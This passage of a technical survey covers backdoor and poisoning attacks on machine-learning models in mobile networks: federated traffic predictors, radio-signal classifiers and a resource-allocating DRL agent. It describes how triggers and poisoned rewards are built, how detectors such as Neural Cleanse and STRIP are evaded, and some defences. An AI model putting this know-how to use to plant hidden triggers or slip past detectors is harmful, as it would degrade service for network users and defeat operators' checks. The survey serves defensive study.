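| Size check and Multi-Krum | 0.116 |

The three rules failed because the server chose 10 of the 100 stations at random in each round. With 20 malicious stations, the average round included two, and the rules were configured for two. But the chance of drawing at least five is about 2.5% per round, so the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is about 92%. Because the malicious updates were so large, one such round could ruin the model.

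The size check compares the length of each update with the median length in that round. The attackers in this test knew about the check and kept their updates small enough to pass, so the test was stricter than many in earlier sections. Combining the check with Multi-Krum nearly restored the original accuracy in Milan. For text messages in Trentino, however, the MSE was 2.23 without an attack, and under attack it was 3.14 with the check alone and 4.25 with both defenses. Zheng and Li suggest that robust rules can discard useful information from honest stations. The risk is greater when cells have very different traffic, because an honest station can then look like an outlier.

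Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, considered an attacker who adds fake base stations instead of taking over real ones. They argue that this is cheaper, but a fake station would still need credentials to join the training. Each fake station sends the model

$$\theta_{\text{fake}} = \theta^t + \eta\,(\hat\theta - \theta^t)$$

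where $\hat\theta$ is a fixed model chosen by the attacker and $\eta$ sets the strength. If the server takes a plain average, a share $p$ of the stations is fake and the honest stations change nothing, then the distance between the shared model and $\hat\theta$ is multiplied by $1-p\eta$ in each round. The attack starts at $\eta$ = 10 and can increase it towards 20. With $p$ = 0.2 and $\eta$ = 20, the factor is −3, so the model overshoots $\hat\theta$ and ends up three times as far away on the other side. Repeated overshooting would explain why the error grew so large under averaging.

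Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of attackers, using the median as the aggregation rule. The table shows the mean absolute error for internet traffic in Milan, which was 0.211 without an attack. They capped errors at 100.

| Share of attackers | Fake stations | Zheng and Li's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.229 | 0.213 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.214 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.269 |
| 30% | 100 | 5.990 |
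| 40% | 100 | 100 |

The damage grew slowly at first and then jumped. The collapse at 20% is surprising, because the median of a group that is 80% honest always lies within the range of the honest values. Small shifts would have to build up over many rounds to cause such an error. Zheng and Li's attack was much weaker here than in their own study. Even with plain averaging, it raised the MSE only from 0.086 to 0.294, so its effect must depend heavily on the training setup.

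Zhang and colleagues' defence removes parameter values more than three standard deviations from the mean. It stopped five older attacks almost completely, but the error under their new attack was still 72. A group of identical fake values inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. If the honest values are close together and a fraction $p$ of all values are fake, the fake ones lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is only 2 when $p$ = 0.2. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the top and bottom 30% of values also left the error at 72. That should have eliminated the fake values if they made up a fifth of the total and all lay on one side.

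Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025), in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*, report much smaller losses in accuracy. Part of their server's calculation counts only whether a station's value is above or below the shared value, so exaggerating the value does not increase its influence. When 30% of stations were malicious, the root mean squared error on Milan data rose by 6% for forecasts one hour ahead and 20% for forecasts a day ahead. They did not test the method against either of the two attacks above.

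Attackers can also adapt to robust aggregation by making their updates resemble honest ones, as *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) found in experiments outside mobile networks. Privacy protection makes these attacks harder to detect. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* points out that many systems use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, but most robust aggregation rules require comparing those updates.

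### A backdoor in federated traffic classification

A traffic classifier labels a connection as, for example, web browsing, email or an attack. Some forms of poisoning leave its overall accuracy intact. In *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024), which used computer-network data, altering the features of 1% of the data left accuracy at about 96%, while the attack success rate (ASR) was also about 96%. Randomly changing 1% of the labels instead reduced accuracy to 4.3%, with an ASR of 95.6%. These two figures add up to almost 100%, so the ASR for changed labels may just be the error rate. It is also unclear how changing so few labels could reduce accuracy so much.

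A backdoor is designed to stay hidden in this way. Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification*, planted one in classifiers of internet traffic that used 216 features of each connection. A genetic algorithm chose which features to alter and what values to give them. It starts with random triggers, keeps mostly the best, and combines and mutates them to produce new ones. The score for each trigger is

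$$\text{score} = \text{ASR} - \gamma \times (\text{loss of accuracy on clean data})$$

where $\gamma$ determines how much the attacker values staying hidden. Each malicious client then adds its trigger to at most half of its training data, with the label it wants. The attack also penalises updates that differ from the honest average, which should help it pass robust aggregation.

With central training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99% to 100% for three neural networks, and their accuracy on clean data was 93% to 96%. Nazzal and colleagues also report an average ASR of 99.98% in the round of the attack, and 98.73% and 98.20% in later rounds. They attribute these figures to central training, which has no such rounds, so the figures probably come from the federated tests. If so, updates from honest participants weakened the backdoor only slightly.

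In the main federated test, 10% of the clients were malicious and attacked in the fourth round. The attack succeeded on all three networks and worked better on the more complex ones. Clean accuracy was largely preserved, although the most complex network was less accurate in the first rounds. All clients had similar data, which makes it easier for a backdoor learned by one client to work in the shared model. Nazzal and colleagues did not test any defence, so it is unclear whether robust aggregation would have removed the backdoor.

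To use the backdoor, the attacker must send traffic with the trigger's feature values. The score does not account for whether real traffic could have those values, and many features of a connection depend on one another. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) planted backdoors in centrally trained classifiers without changing any labels, and it describes such dependencies as a major obstacle to poisoning network data.

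## Backdoors in radio-signal classifiers and the Neural Cleanse test

The backdoor in internet-traffic classifiers relied on feature values that real connections might never have. An attacker targeting a classifier of raw radio signals has more freedom, because a transmitter can send almost any waveform. Researchers have planted backdoors in such classifiers since 2019 and tried to find them with two general-purpose detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP.

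A radio receiver turns the incoming signal into pairs of numbers called I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). Each pair is a point on a plane. The point's distance from the centre is the signal's amplitude at that moment, and its angle is the signal's phase. A modulation scheme is a set of such points, each representing some bits. QPSK, for example, uses four points at equal amplitude, 90 degrees apart.

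The classifiers in this section take a short run of pairs, called a segment, and identify either the modulation scheme or the transmitter. They are useful for recognising unknown signals in shared spectrum and for checking a device's identity. A phone doesn't need one for its own 5G connection, because the base station specifies which modulation scheme to use.

### A phase shift as the trigger

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a very simple trigger. They rotated every point of a signal around the centre by the same angle $\theta$:

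$$x' = x\,e^{j\theta}, \qquad x = I + jQ$$

A rotation of 36 degrees moves the point (1, 0) to about (0.81, 0.59). The amplitude stays the same, so a check on signal power would not detect the change.

The attacker can alter the training data but doesn't know the model. In the test, the attacker rotated some 16QAM signals and relabeled them as 8PSK. The aim was for the trained model to classify any 16QAM signal with the same rotation as 8PSK. With 100 samples (10%) poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every noise level. Even with 400 poisoned samples, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of a model trained without poisoning.

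The test used only two labels, so random guessing would produce the attacker's label half the time. It drew on a public dataset that includes signals 100 times weaker than the noise. For those signals, a high attack success rate may only mean that the classifier tends to output 8PSK when it can't recognise them.

In *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG*, Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener (2022) applied this attack to a simulated base station. A sensor compresses the signal it receives, and a neural network at the base station classifies the result as BPSK or QPSK. The trigger was a 36-degree rotation, and the attacker wanted the network to classify BPSK signals as QPSK.

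| Poisoned share of training data | BPSK with trigger labelled QPSK | Clean BPSK labelled correctly | Clean QPSK labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| 20% | 93% | 87% | 94% |
| 30% | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| 40% | 96% | 80% | 96% |

More poisoning made the trigger more reliable, but it also made the classifier mislabel more clean BPSK signals, which a developer might notice. According to the paper, an attacker could hide a backdoor like this in an xApp.

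A phase-shift trigger may not survive in a real receiver. The radio channel and the electronics at both ends also rotate the signal by an unknown angle, and receivers normally estimate that angle and correct for it. If the correction happens before classification, it could remove the trigger too.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tested three defences. Adding random rotations to the data made the classifier much less accurate on clean signals. The other two examine the activations, the values inside the network's last hidden layer. A statistical test for outliers missed the attack when the attacker had poisoned only a few samples. Activation clustering, which groups samples with similar activations, still found it. This method needs the training data, which an operator who buys a finished model may not have.

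### Optimising the trigger and the model together

In 2023, Zhao, Tang and colleagues argued in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification* that outlier filters could easily detect rotated signals, and they designed a trigger that resembles the signal around it. The 2024 journal version, *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues, added an attack that leaves the training labels unchanged.

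The attacker works for a company that trains models for others. A developer sends the company a model design and training data, and accepts the trained model if it does well on private test data. To use the backdoor later, the attacker must add the trigger to the samples inside the receiver, for example through malware on a software-defined radio.

The trigger $\delta$ is a list of I and Q values that the attacker adds to at most 10% of the pairs in a segment. It starts as random noise with the same variance as the signal. The attacker then adjusts the trigger and the model together to reduce

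$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(F(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \Big[\alpha\, L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + \beta\, M(x+\delta,\, x)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the model, $L$ is the classification loss, and $M$ is the mean squared difference between the altered and original segments. The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean signals. In the second sum, the $\alpha$ term makes the trigger work and the $\beta$ term keeps it small. Training changes the model's parameters to lower both sums and changes the trigger to lower the second. The model therefore learns to respond to the trigger while the trigger shrinks to something the model can still recognise.

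This is the poison-label version, in which every poisoned example has the attacker's target label. Someone who compared the recordings with their labels might notice the mismatch. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker cannot change or choose the labels.

Tang and colleagues' clean-label attacker leaves the labels alone but still controls the training. For poisoned examples, the attacker replaces the loss with its reciprocal:

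$$\frac{1}{L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big)}$$

The reciprocal of the loss falls as the loss rises, so training teaches the model to misclassify these examples even though their labels are correct. The manipulation would be visible in the training code but not in the labels. The formula pushes the model away from the correct label but does not specify the attacker's target, and the paper does not make clear what directs the errors toward that target.

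The clean-label version adds a second, very faint perturbation to the whole segment during training. This perturbation blurs the features of the true class so that the model relies more on the trigger.

Tang and colleagues placed the trigger at the start of the segment, at regular intervals or at random points. The position made little difference, so the table gives the range over all three.

| Version | Task | ASR | Accuracy on clean signals | Accuracy of a clean model | Normalised error |
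|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-label | Modulation | 100% | 92.1–92.5% | 92.5% | 0.011–0.012 |
| Poison-label | Device identity | 99.3–99.6% | 97.7–98.6% | 98.2% | 0.0024 or less |
| Clean-label | Modulation | 99.5–100% | 92.6–93.5% | 92.5% | 0.084–0.091 |
| Clean-label | Device identity | 99.8–100% | 97.7–98.3% | 98.2% | 0.062–0.069 |

The attack success rate was above 99.2% in every case, and any drop in accuracy was less than 0.6 percentage points. Poisoning 1.4% of the training data was enough in most cases, but the clean-label attack on device identity needed 4% to exceed a 99% success rate.

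Tang and colleagues do not report how often the same trigger fools a model without a backdoor. The comparison matters because a universal perturbation might also have fooled the model without any interference in training.

### How well the trigger is hidden

The last column of the table is the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which divides the energy of the change by the variation in the original segment:

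$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Tang and colleagues treat any NMSE below 1 as well hidden. This limit is lenient because adding noise as strong as the signal to the whole segment would give an NMSE of about 1.

The change is also concentrated in a small part of the signal. The NMSE of 0.091 is an average over all the pairs, but the trigger affects at most a tenth of them. On those pairs, the change has at least 91% as much energy as the signal. A receiver that compared the energy of short stretches of signal might detect it, especially if the whole trigger is at the start of the segment. The poison-label trigger for modulation is much fainter, with about 12% of the signal's energy on the pairs it affects.

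The modulation recordings were also unusually clean, with noise at a thousandth of the signal's power. Even the fainter trigger had about 12 times the energy of this noise. In poorer reception, noise would make the trigger harder for a person to find but also harder for the model to recognise.

### How close the recordings are to 5G

The modulation dataset contains 98,304 segments recorded at 900 MHz, with 4,096 for each of 24 schemes. Each segment has 1,024 pairs. The device dataset contains 2,500,800 segments of 128 pairs from 16 radios of the same model, which sent WiFi signals to a receiver two feet away.

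Tang and colleagues describe both datasets as WiFi samples, but this does not fit the first well because it includes 32PSK, a scheme that neither WiFi nor 5G uses. The device dataset is closer to 5G, because modern WiFi and 5G both divide data among many narrow frequencies (OFDM). But a signal changes very little over two feet, whereas a phone's signal may pass through walls and change as the user moves.

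The attack worked on two common types of signal classifier, but neither dataset contains 5G signals, so its success rate in a mobile network could be quite different.

### How Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a test for backdoors in a trained model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have the poisoned training data.

The test relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. In a clean image classifier, turning every picture of another animal into a "cat" should take a large change. If the model has a backdoor for "cat", adding the small trigger is enough. Wang and colleagues express this as

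$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \ne t}\, \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ is the smallest change that gives every input the label $i$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger for the attacker's label $t$.

To estimate these changes, the test searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that it can apply to any input:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

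Each entry of the mask lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the input value stays as it was, and at 1, the pattern replaces it completely. For each label $t$, the search minimises

$$\sum_{x} L\big(F(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The first part falls as more of the clean samples receive the label $t$. The second part is the sum of the mask's entries, so minimizing it favors a change that affects few positions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For a model with five labels, the test produces five masks.

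The test then checks whether any mask is abnormally small. It takes the median of the mask sizes, calculates how far each size is from the median, and takes the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index for a mask of size $s_i$ is

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test reports a backdoor if a mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. These two invented models show the calculation for the fifth label:

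| Mask sizes | Median | Distances from median | MAD | Index of fifth label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 42, 38, 41, 6 | 40 | 0, 2, 2, 1, 34 | 2 | 34 / 2.97 ≈ 11.5 |
| 40, 42, 38, 41, 37 | 40 | 0, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 / 2.97 ≈ 1.0 |

The test flags the first model but not the second. If it used the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of size 6 would score just under 2 and go undetected, because the mask itself would lower the mean and increase the standard deviation. Using the median avoids this problem as long as most labels are clean.

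When the test finds a backdoor, the small mask and its pattern also give an approximate copy of the trigger. Wang and colleagues use this copy to filter out suspicious inputs, remove the parts of the network that respond to the trigger, or retrain the network to ignore it.

The index cannot flag a backdoor in a model with only two labels, such as the xApp that labels signals "interference" or "no interference". The median is halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are the same distance from it, and the MAD equals that distance. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the masks is. The operator could instead compare the xApp's masks with those of a trusted model trained for the same task.

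### How STRIP checks each input

STRIP checks inputs while the model is running. It makes many distorted copies of each input, typically by mixing it with clean examples, and sends them to the model. Copies of a clean signal should receive a variety of labels, but copies of a signal containing a trigger should mostly receive the attacker's label, because the trigger overrides the signal's other features.

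STRIP measures this variety with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to label $i$. If a model with four labels considers them equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one label 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24. STRIP averages the entropy over the copies and treats a very low value as a sign of a trigger.

STRIP needs the model's output probabilities but not its parameters, so an operator could use it on some closed vendor models. But it requires an extra run of the model for every copy. If the spectrogram classifier from the earlier testbed took 44 milliseconds per copy, 20 copies would take 880 milliseconds, nearly the one-second limit for near-real-time control. Processing the copies together could reduce this time.

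### Why the optimised trigger passed both tests

Tang and colleagues report that the anomaly index stayed below 2 for both tasks and all three trigger positions in the poison-label version. The clean-label version also passed Neural Cleanse. In the STRIP test, entropies for the backdoored modulation classifier lay between 0 and 0.4, much like those for a clean classifier.

The STRIP result is weaker evidence than it appears. A classifier that gave all 24 schemes equal probability would have an entropy of about 4.6 bits. The reported values reach only 0.4, so even the clean model gave nearly the same answer for every distorted copy. The distortions may have been too weak to change the labels of clean signals, in which case STRIP could not have detected a trigger. A fairer test would first increase the distortion until clean signals produced varied labels.

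The trigger probably escaped Neural Cleanse because it changes many positions, though the paper doesn't explain how it escaped. The mask's size depends mainly on how many positions change. A trigger on 10% of a 1,024-pair segment affects about 102 pairs, so its mask may be fairly large even if each change is small. The attack's $\beta$ term weakens the changes but does not reduce the number of affected pairs.

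The masks for clean labels may also be small, since universal perturbations work even on models without a backdoor. Suppose the masks for the clean labels have sizes 16, 19, 14 and 18, and the mask for the attacker's label has size 13. The median is 16, the median absolute deviation is 2 and the attacker's label has an index of 1.0, so the test does not flag it. Tang and colleagues report only the index, not the mask sizes, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

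Phase shifts create a different problem for Neural Cleanse, because no single pattern can reproduce their effect on every input. A rotation changes each signal differently, moving a point at (1, 0) upwards and a point at (0, 1) to the left. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues explain the same problem for images. Methods that reconstruct a trigger assume a fixed pattern in the input, they write, so these methods miss triggers such as a change of artistic style.

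### Distortion from a power amplifier

Two simulated attacks, published in 2025 and 2026, poison the training signals before transmission. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2025), the trigger comes from the transmitter's power amplifier. An amplifier cuts off any peak above its maximum output amplitude. This happens regularly with OFDM signals, which have occasional high peaks.

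The attacker looks for samples within 10% of the amplifier's limit and raises them just above it. The amplifier cuts them off, and the resulting distortion serves as the trigger. The attacker also changes the labels of these samples to the target scheme. No sample changes by much more than a tenth of the limit, and the distortion resembles the kind that amplifiers normally produce.

The classifier had to recognise 11 schemes. With 5% of the training signals poisoned and a signal 8 decibels stronger than the noise, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 95%. The phase-shift attack needed 12% of the training signals poisoned to reach the same ASR. The ASR stayed above 92% as the signal strength varied from 8 decibels below the noise to 10 decibels above it, and accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of the original.

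Salmi and Bogucka argue that their attack is more practical because the attacker does not have to break into the dataset. But the attacker still has to change the labels, which requires access to the dataset or to whoever assigns them.

Using the backdoor is also harder than planting it. The attacker trains a neural network to imitate the amplifier, uses it to estimate the distortion, and transmits that distortion at the same time as someone else's signal. Salmi and Bogucka cite the phase-shift study as evidence that the channel doesn't affect triggers. In that study, however, the attacker rotated its own signal, so the signal and trigger travelled together. In the amplifier attack, they come from different places and reach the receiver through different channels. The simulation adds the trigger directly to the test signals, so it avoids the timing and power problems an attacker faces over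 the air.

### Using explainable AI to place the trigger

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes the other attack. The attacker chooses where to put the trigger using explainable AI, a set of methods for finding out which parts of an input influence a model's output.

The attacker divides each signal into 10 or 20 windows and replaces random combinations of them with windows from other signals. The resulting changes in the target label's score show how much each window matters, and the attacker puts the trigger in the most influential one. The trigger combines a typical window from the target class with the main way such windows vary.

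Salmi and Bogucka describe this as a black-box attack in which the attacker has only the training data. But the method needs a model's scores to rank the windows, so the attacker would have to query the target or train a surrogate on the same data.

The table shows the ASR against a convolutional network, one of the three neural networks. "Random noise" is an earlier attack that adds faint noise at random points, and "random patterns" is one that adds two randomly generated patterns, one to the I values and one to the Q values.

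| Signal strength relative to noise | Random noise | Random patterns | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The new attack has a clear advantage only when the signal is weak. At −16 dB, the noise is 40 times as strong as the signal, and a classifier may give one label to most signals it can't recognise. The paper does not report how often clean signals at this level receive the attacker's label, so it is unclear how much of the 68.7% is due to the trigger.

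Salmi and Bogucka report a poisoned share of about 4%, which is the share of samples altered within a signal (20 out of 512). The 5% in the amplifier study is the share of training signals that the attacker poisoned, so the two figures cannot be used to tell which attack needs less poisoned data.

### How the defences performed against both attacks

Both studies tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP and activation clustering. The explainable-AI study also ran them on the two earlier attacks:

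| Attack | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP detection | Activation clustering detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.1 | 60% | 29.3% |
| Random patterns | 2.6 | 95% | 72.2% |
| Explainable AI | 0.92–1.13 | 54% | 8.15% |

All three defences did best against the attack that used random patterns, which was the only one Neural Cleanse flagged. That fits the design of Neural Cleanse, because it searches for one pattern that works on every input.

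The amplifier attack also evaded all three tests. Its average entropy under STRIP was 1.81 with the trigger and 1.83 without it, a difference almost impossible to detect. Both values are well above the 0.4 in Tang and colleagues' test, which makes this a more convincing failure of STRIP. Activation clustering found almost no separation between clean and triggered signals. Its score was 0.07, while a successful detection should exceed 0.4.

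Neural Cleanse may miss the backdoor because Salmi and Bogucka's attack picks a different distortion at random each time, so there is no single pattern to find. Salmi and Bogucka instead explain that Neural Cleanse cannot represent the cut-off peaks as a pattern added to the signal. That explanation seems weaker because their own attack adds the estimated distortion to the signal when it activates the backdoor.

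However, the Neural Cleanse figures are hard to interpret. In the amplifier study, Salmi and Bogucka report that all 11 labels had an index between 0.92 and 1.13. With the standard formula, the label with the median mask size always scores 0, and at least six of the 11 must score 0.67 or less. The reported range must therefore come from a different calculation.

The explainable-AI study reports the same range, the same entropy gap of 0.02 and a nearly identical STRIP detection rate for a different attack on longer signals. Independent tests seem unlikely to produce such similar results. Another group would need to repeat the tests before an operator could conclude that these triggers escape Neural Cleanse.

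### Using Neural Cleanse on an xApp

All the Neural Cleanse results above come from signal classifiers that ran outside an O-RAN system. Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener discussed backdoors in xApps, but they did not build their classifier as an xApp or test it with Neural Cleanse.

To run the test on an xApp, an operator would need the model itself, because the search uses the model's gradients to adjust the mask and pattern. The operator would also need clean samples with correct labels, and the model would have to choose from a fixed list of labels. A vendor could run the test for the operator, but this would offer little protection if the vendor had planted the backdoor.

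The power-saving rApp described earlier would be a reasonable candidate for Neural Cleanse because it chooses among six actions. A mask that forced it to switch off both capacity cells by changing only a few PRB readings would stand out if the other five actions required many more changes. A traffic forecaster outputs a number instead of a label, so the operator would first have to divide its forecasts into ranges. The test is poorly suited to a closed DRL xApp, because the operator cannot inspect its parameters and its actions have no single correct label.

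An operator that compresses a model before installing it should test the compressed version, because compression can activate a dormant backdoor. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, built image classifiers whose backdoor did nothing until someone converted the model from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, a common way to make models smaller and faster. Neural Cleanse and STRIP found no backdoor in the original models, but after conversion with standard tools, the trigger worked almost 100% of the time. Ma and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the original model's parameters before conversion could prevent the attack.

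## A backdoored agent that allocates radio resources to network slices

Lacava and colleagues planted a backdoor in a DRL agent that divides a base station's spectrum among network slices. They ran the agent as an xApp on a working near-real-time RIC and measured how the trigger affected a phone's connection, whereas the backdoors in signal classifiers produced wrong labels on recorded or simulated signals. Their open-source framework, MalO-RAN, replays recorded network data to an agent during training and lets an attacker alter the data and the rewards.

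### The agent and its reward

In this network, each base station divided 50 PRBs among three slices: one for broadband, one for sensors and other machines, and one for services that need low delay.

The training data came from Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios transmit signals and programmable chips alter them as distance and obstacles would. The public dataset covers 73 hours of operation with seven base stations and 42 phones, and includes each phone's KPIs every 250 milliseconds. Broadband users received a steady 4 Mbit/s, machine users about 30 kbit/s and low-delay users about 10 kbit/s, so the broadband slice needed by far the most PRBs.

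The agent chooses among 21 allocations, the only ones that occur in the dataset. Each gives a slice between 3 and 42 PRBs. The agent is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and it learned through proximal policy optimisation, the method used for the vehicle xApp described earlier. Its reward at time $t$ adds up how well the three slices are served:

$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{\text{PRBs granted to slice } i}{\text{PRBs requested by slice } i}$$

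The attacker wants the agent to give the broadband slice only 3 PRBs whenever the trigger appears. A company could use such a backdoor to slow down a competitor's customers.

This action harms users more than it lowers the agent's reward, because the reward formula counts every slice equally. Suppose the broadband slice requests 30 PRBs and the other two request 6 and 3. If all three get what they request, the reward is 3. If the broadband slice gets only 3 PRBs and the others are still fully served, the reward is 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1. The reward falls by only 30%, although the broadband slice makes up 77% of the demand.

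### Two ways to teach the backdoor

To backdoor an agent, the attacker has to make the target action look rewarding whenever the trigger is present, because there are no labels to falsify. Lacava and colleagues compared two published methods for doing this, TrojDRL and SleeperNets.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, poisoned agents that were learning to play Atari video games. The attack works while the agent plays:

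1. At regular intervals, the attacker adds the trigger to the agent's input.
2. The agent chooses an action. A "strong" attacker overrides the choice, using the target action half the time and a different action the other half. A "weak" attacker leaves the choice alone.
3. The attacker sets the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other action.
4. The agent learns from this step together with the honest ones.

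Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training inputs (0.025%) was enough to make the agents choose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

The weakness of this method is that an agent also cares about later rewards. If the target action leads to a bad situation, a fixed bonus may not make up for it. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that for any fixed bonus, there are tasks in which the method fails. Their own attack waits until it can take the later rewards into account:

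1. The agent completes an episode, which is a run of consecutive decisions, without interference.
2. The attacker picks random steps from the record of that episode. The poisoning budget limits the share of inputs the attacker may alter.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to the recorded input at each chosen step.
4. The attacker rewrites the reward for that step and for the step before it.
5. The agent learns from the altered record.

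At a poisoned step $t$, the new reward is

$$r'_t = \pm c - \alpha\gamma V_{t+1}$$

The sign is positive if the agent took the target action and negative if it did not, and $c$ is a constant. $V_{t+1}$ is the total reward the agent collected after step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the later reward the attacker cancels.

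This invented example uses $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ and omits the discount for simplicity. Giving the broadband slice too few resources lets unsent data pile up, so the agent receives less reward afterwards.

| Action at the triggered step | Later rewards | Total with fixed ±0.5 | Total with SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband gets 3 PRBs (target) | 20 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Broadband gets 30 PRBs | 22 | 21.5 | −0.5 |

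With the fixed change, the agent still does better by giving the slice 30 PRBs, so it learns to ignore the trigger. SleeperNets cancels the later rewards, so the target action is the better choice.

But the triggered step is now worth far less than the honest step it replaced, so the agent might learn to avoid whatever led to it. The attacker changes the previous reward to make up the difference. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the attack, the best policy under the altered rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves like the best honest policy. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs in normal data.

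### How often the backdoor worked

Lacava and colleagues tried two triggers. The "in-range" trigger sets the number of connected phones to 19 and the power headroom to 15. Power headroom is a phone's report of how much more transmission power it has available. The "negative" trigger sets the amount of data waiting for the phone to −1 byte, its download throughput to −2 Mbit/s and its packet count to −3.

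The table shows the ASR, averaged over three sizes of the constant $c$ (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5).

| Poisoning budget | SleeperNets, in-range | SleeperNets, negative | TrojDRL, in-range | TrojDRL, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

An agent that chose at random among the 21 allocations would pick the target 4.8% of the time. TrojDRL never reached that rate, which makes sense because a trained agent has good reason to avoid starving the broadband slice. TrojDRL's agents received the same triggers as SleeperNets' agents and almost never chose 3 PRBs, so the trigger values alone do not explain SleeperNets' success.

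The jump between 0.5% and 1% resembles one in the original SleeperNets experiments, where the attack's ASR on a simulated motorway rose from 1.1% with a budget of 0.1% to 95.1% with a budget of 0.25%. The O-RAN agent needed a larger budget, which Lacava and colleagues attribute to its larger set of actions and more complex data.

They attribute TrojDRL's failure to its fixed reward change, which cannot adapt to different network conditions. The size of the change may also matter. The original attack used ±1, the full range of rewards in its games. The largest change in the O-RAN tests was 0.5, while a fully served network earns a reward of about 3. In the motorway task, Rathbun and colleagues raised TrojDRL's ASR from 4.3% to 57.2% by quadrupling the reward change.

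TrojDRL can succeed on this kind of data. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) used it to plant a backdoor in an agent trained on recordings from the same Colosseum dataset, and the ASR was 100%. Their agent had only two actions, and the attacker put the trigger in about half of the training episodes.

### Why more poisoning made the attack fail

SleeperNets stopped working at a budget of 25%. Lacava and colleagues say the cause is hard to determine, but one of their two possible explanations is that the altered KPIs were inconsistent with the rewards that came with them, so the agent learned to ignore them.

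This is hard to reconcile with the choice of triggers. Neither trigger occurs in the honest data, so every trigger the agent received came with an altered reward. More poisoning should have given the agent more evidence that the trigger mattered, unless the altered rewards varied too much for it to learn from them.

The other explanation is that the altered rewards dominated early training, so the agent learned to choose 3 PRBs with or without the trigger. The attack then stopped because the SleeperNets software skips poisoning whenever the current ASR is 100%, and an agent that always starves the slice has an ASR of 100%. No operator would install such an agent because it would be useless.

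But an agent that always chose 3 PRBs would also have an ASR close to 100% in the final test, where the measured ASR was about 1%. The explanation therefore works only if the agent later abandoned that action, after learning from unpoisoned rewards to choose better. The attack should then have resumed, because the ASR had fallen below 100%. The researchers limited the length of training, so it may have ended before the agent could relearn the backdoor.

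Measuring how often the agent chose 3 PRBs without the trigger, at several points during training, would help settle the question. Other experiments suggest that a backdoor can survive heavy poisoning. In the motorway task, SleeperNets still had an ASR of 99.9% with a poisoning budget of 5%, but the agent's performance without the trigger fell to 77% of an honest agent's, which a buyer could notice.

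The O-RAN tests included no values between 10% and 25%, so the point at which the attack fails is unknown. An attacker would have little reason to go above 10%, because 1% worked about as well.

### What simple checks on the input would catch

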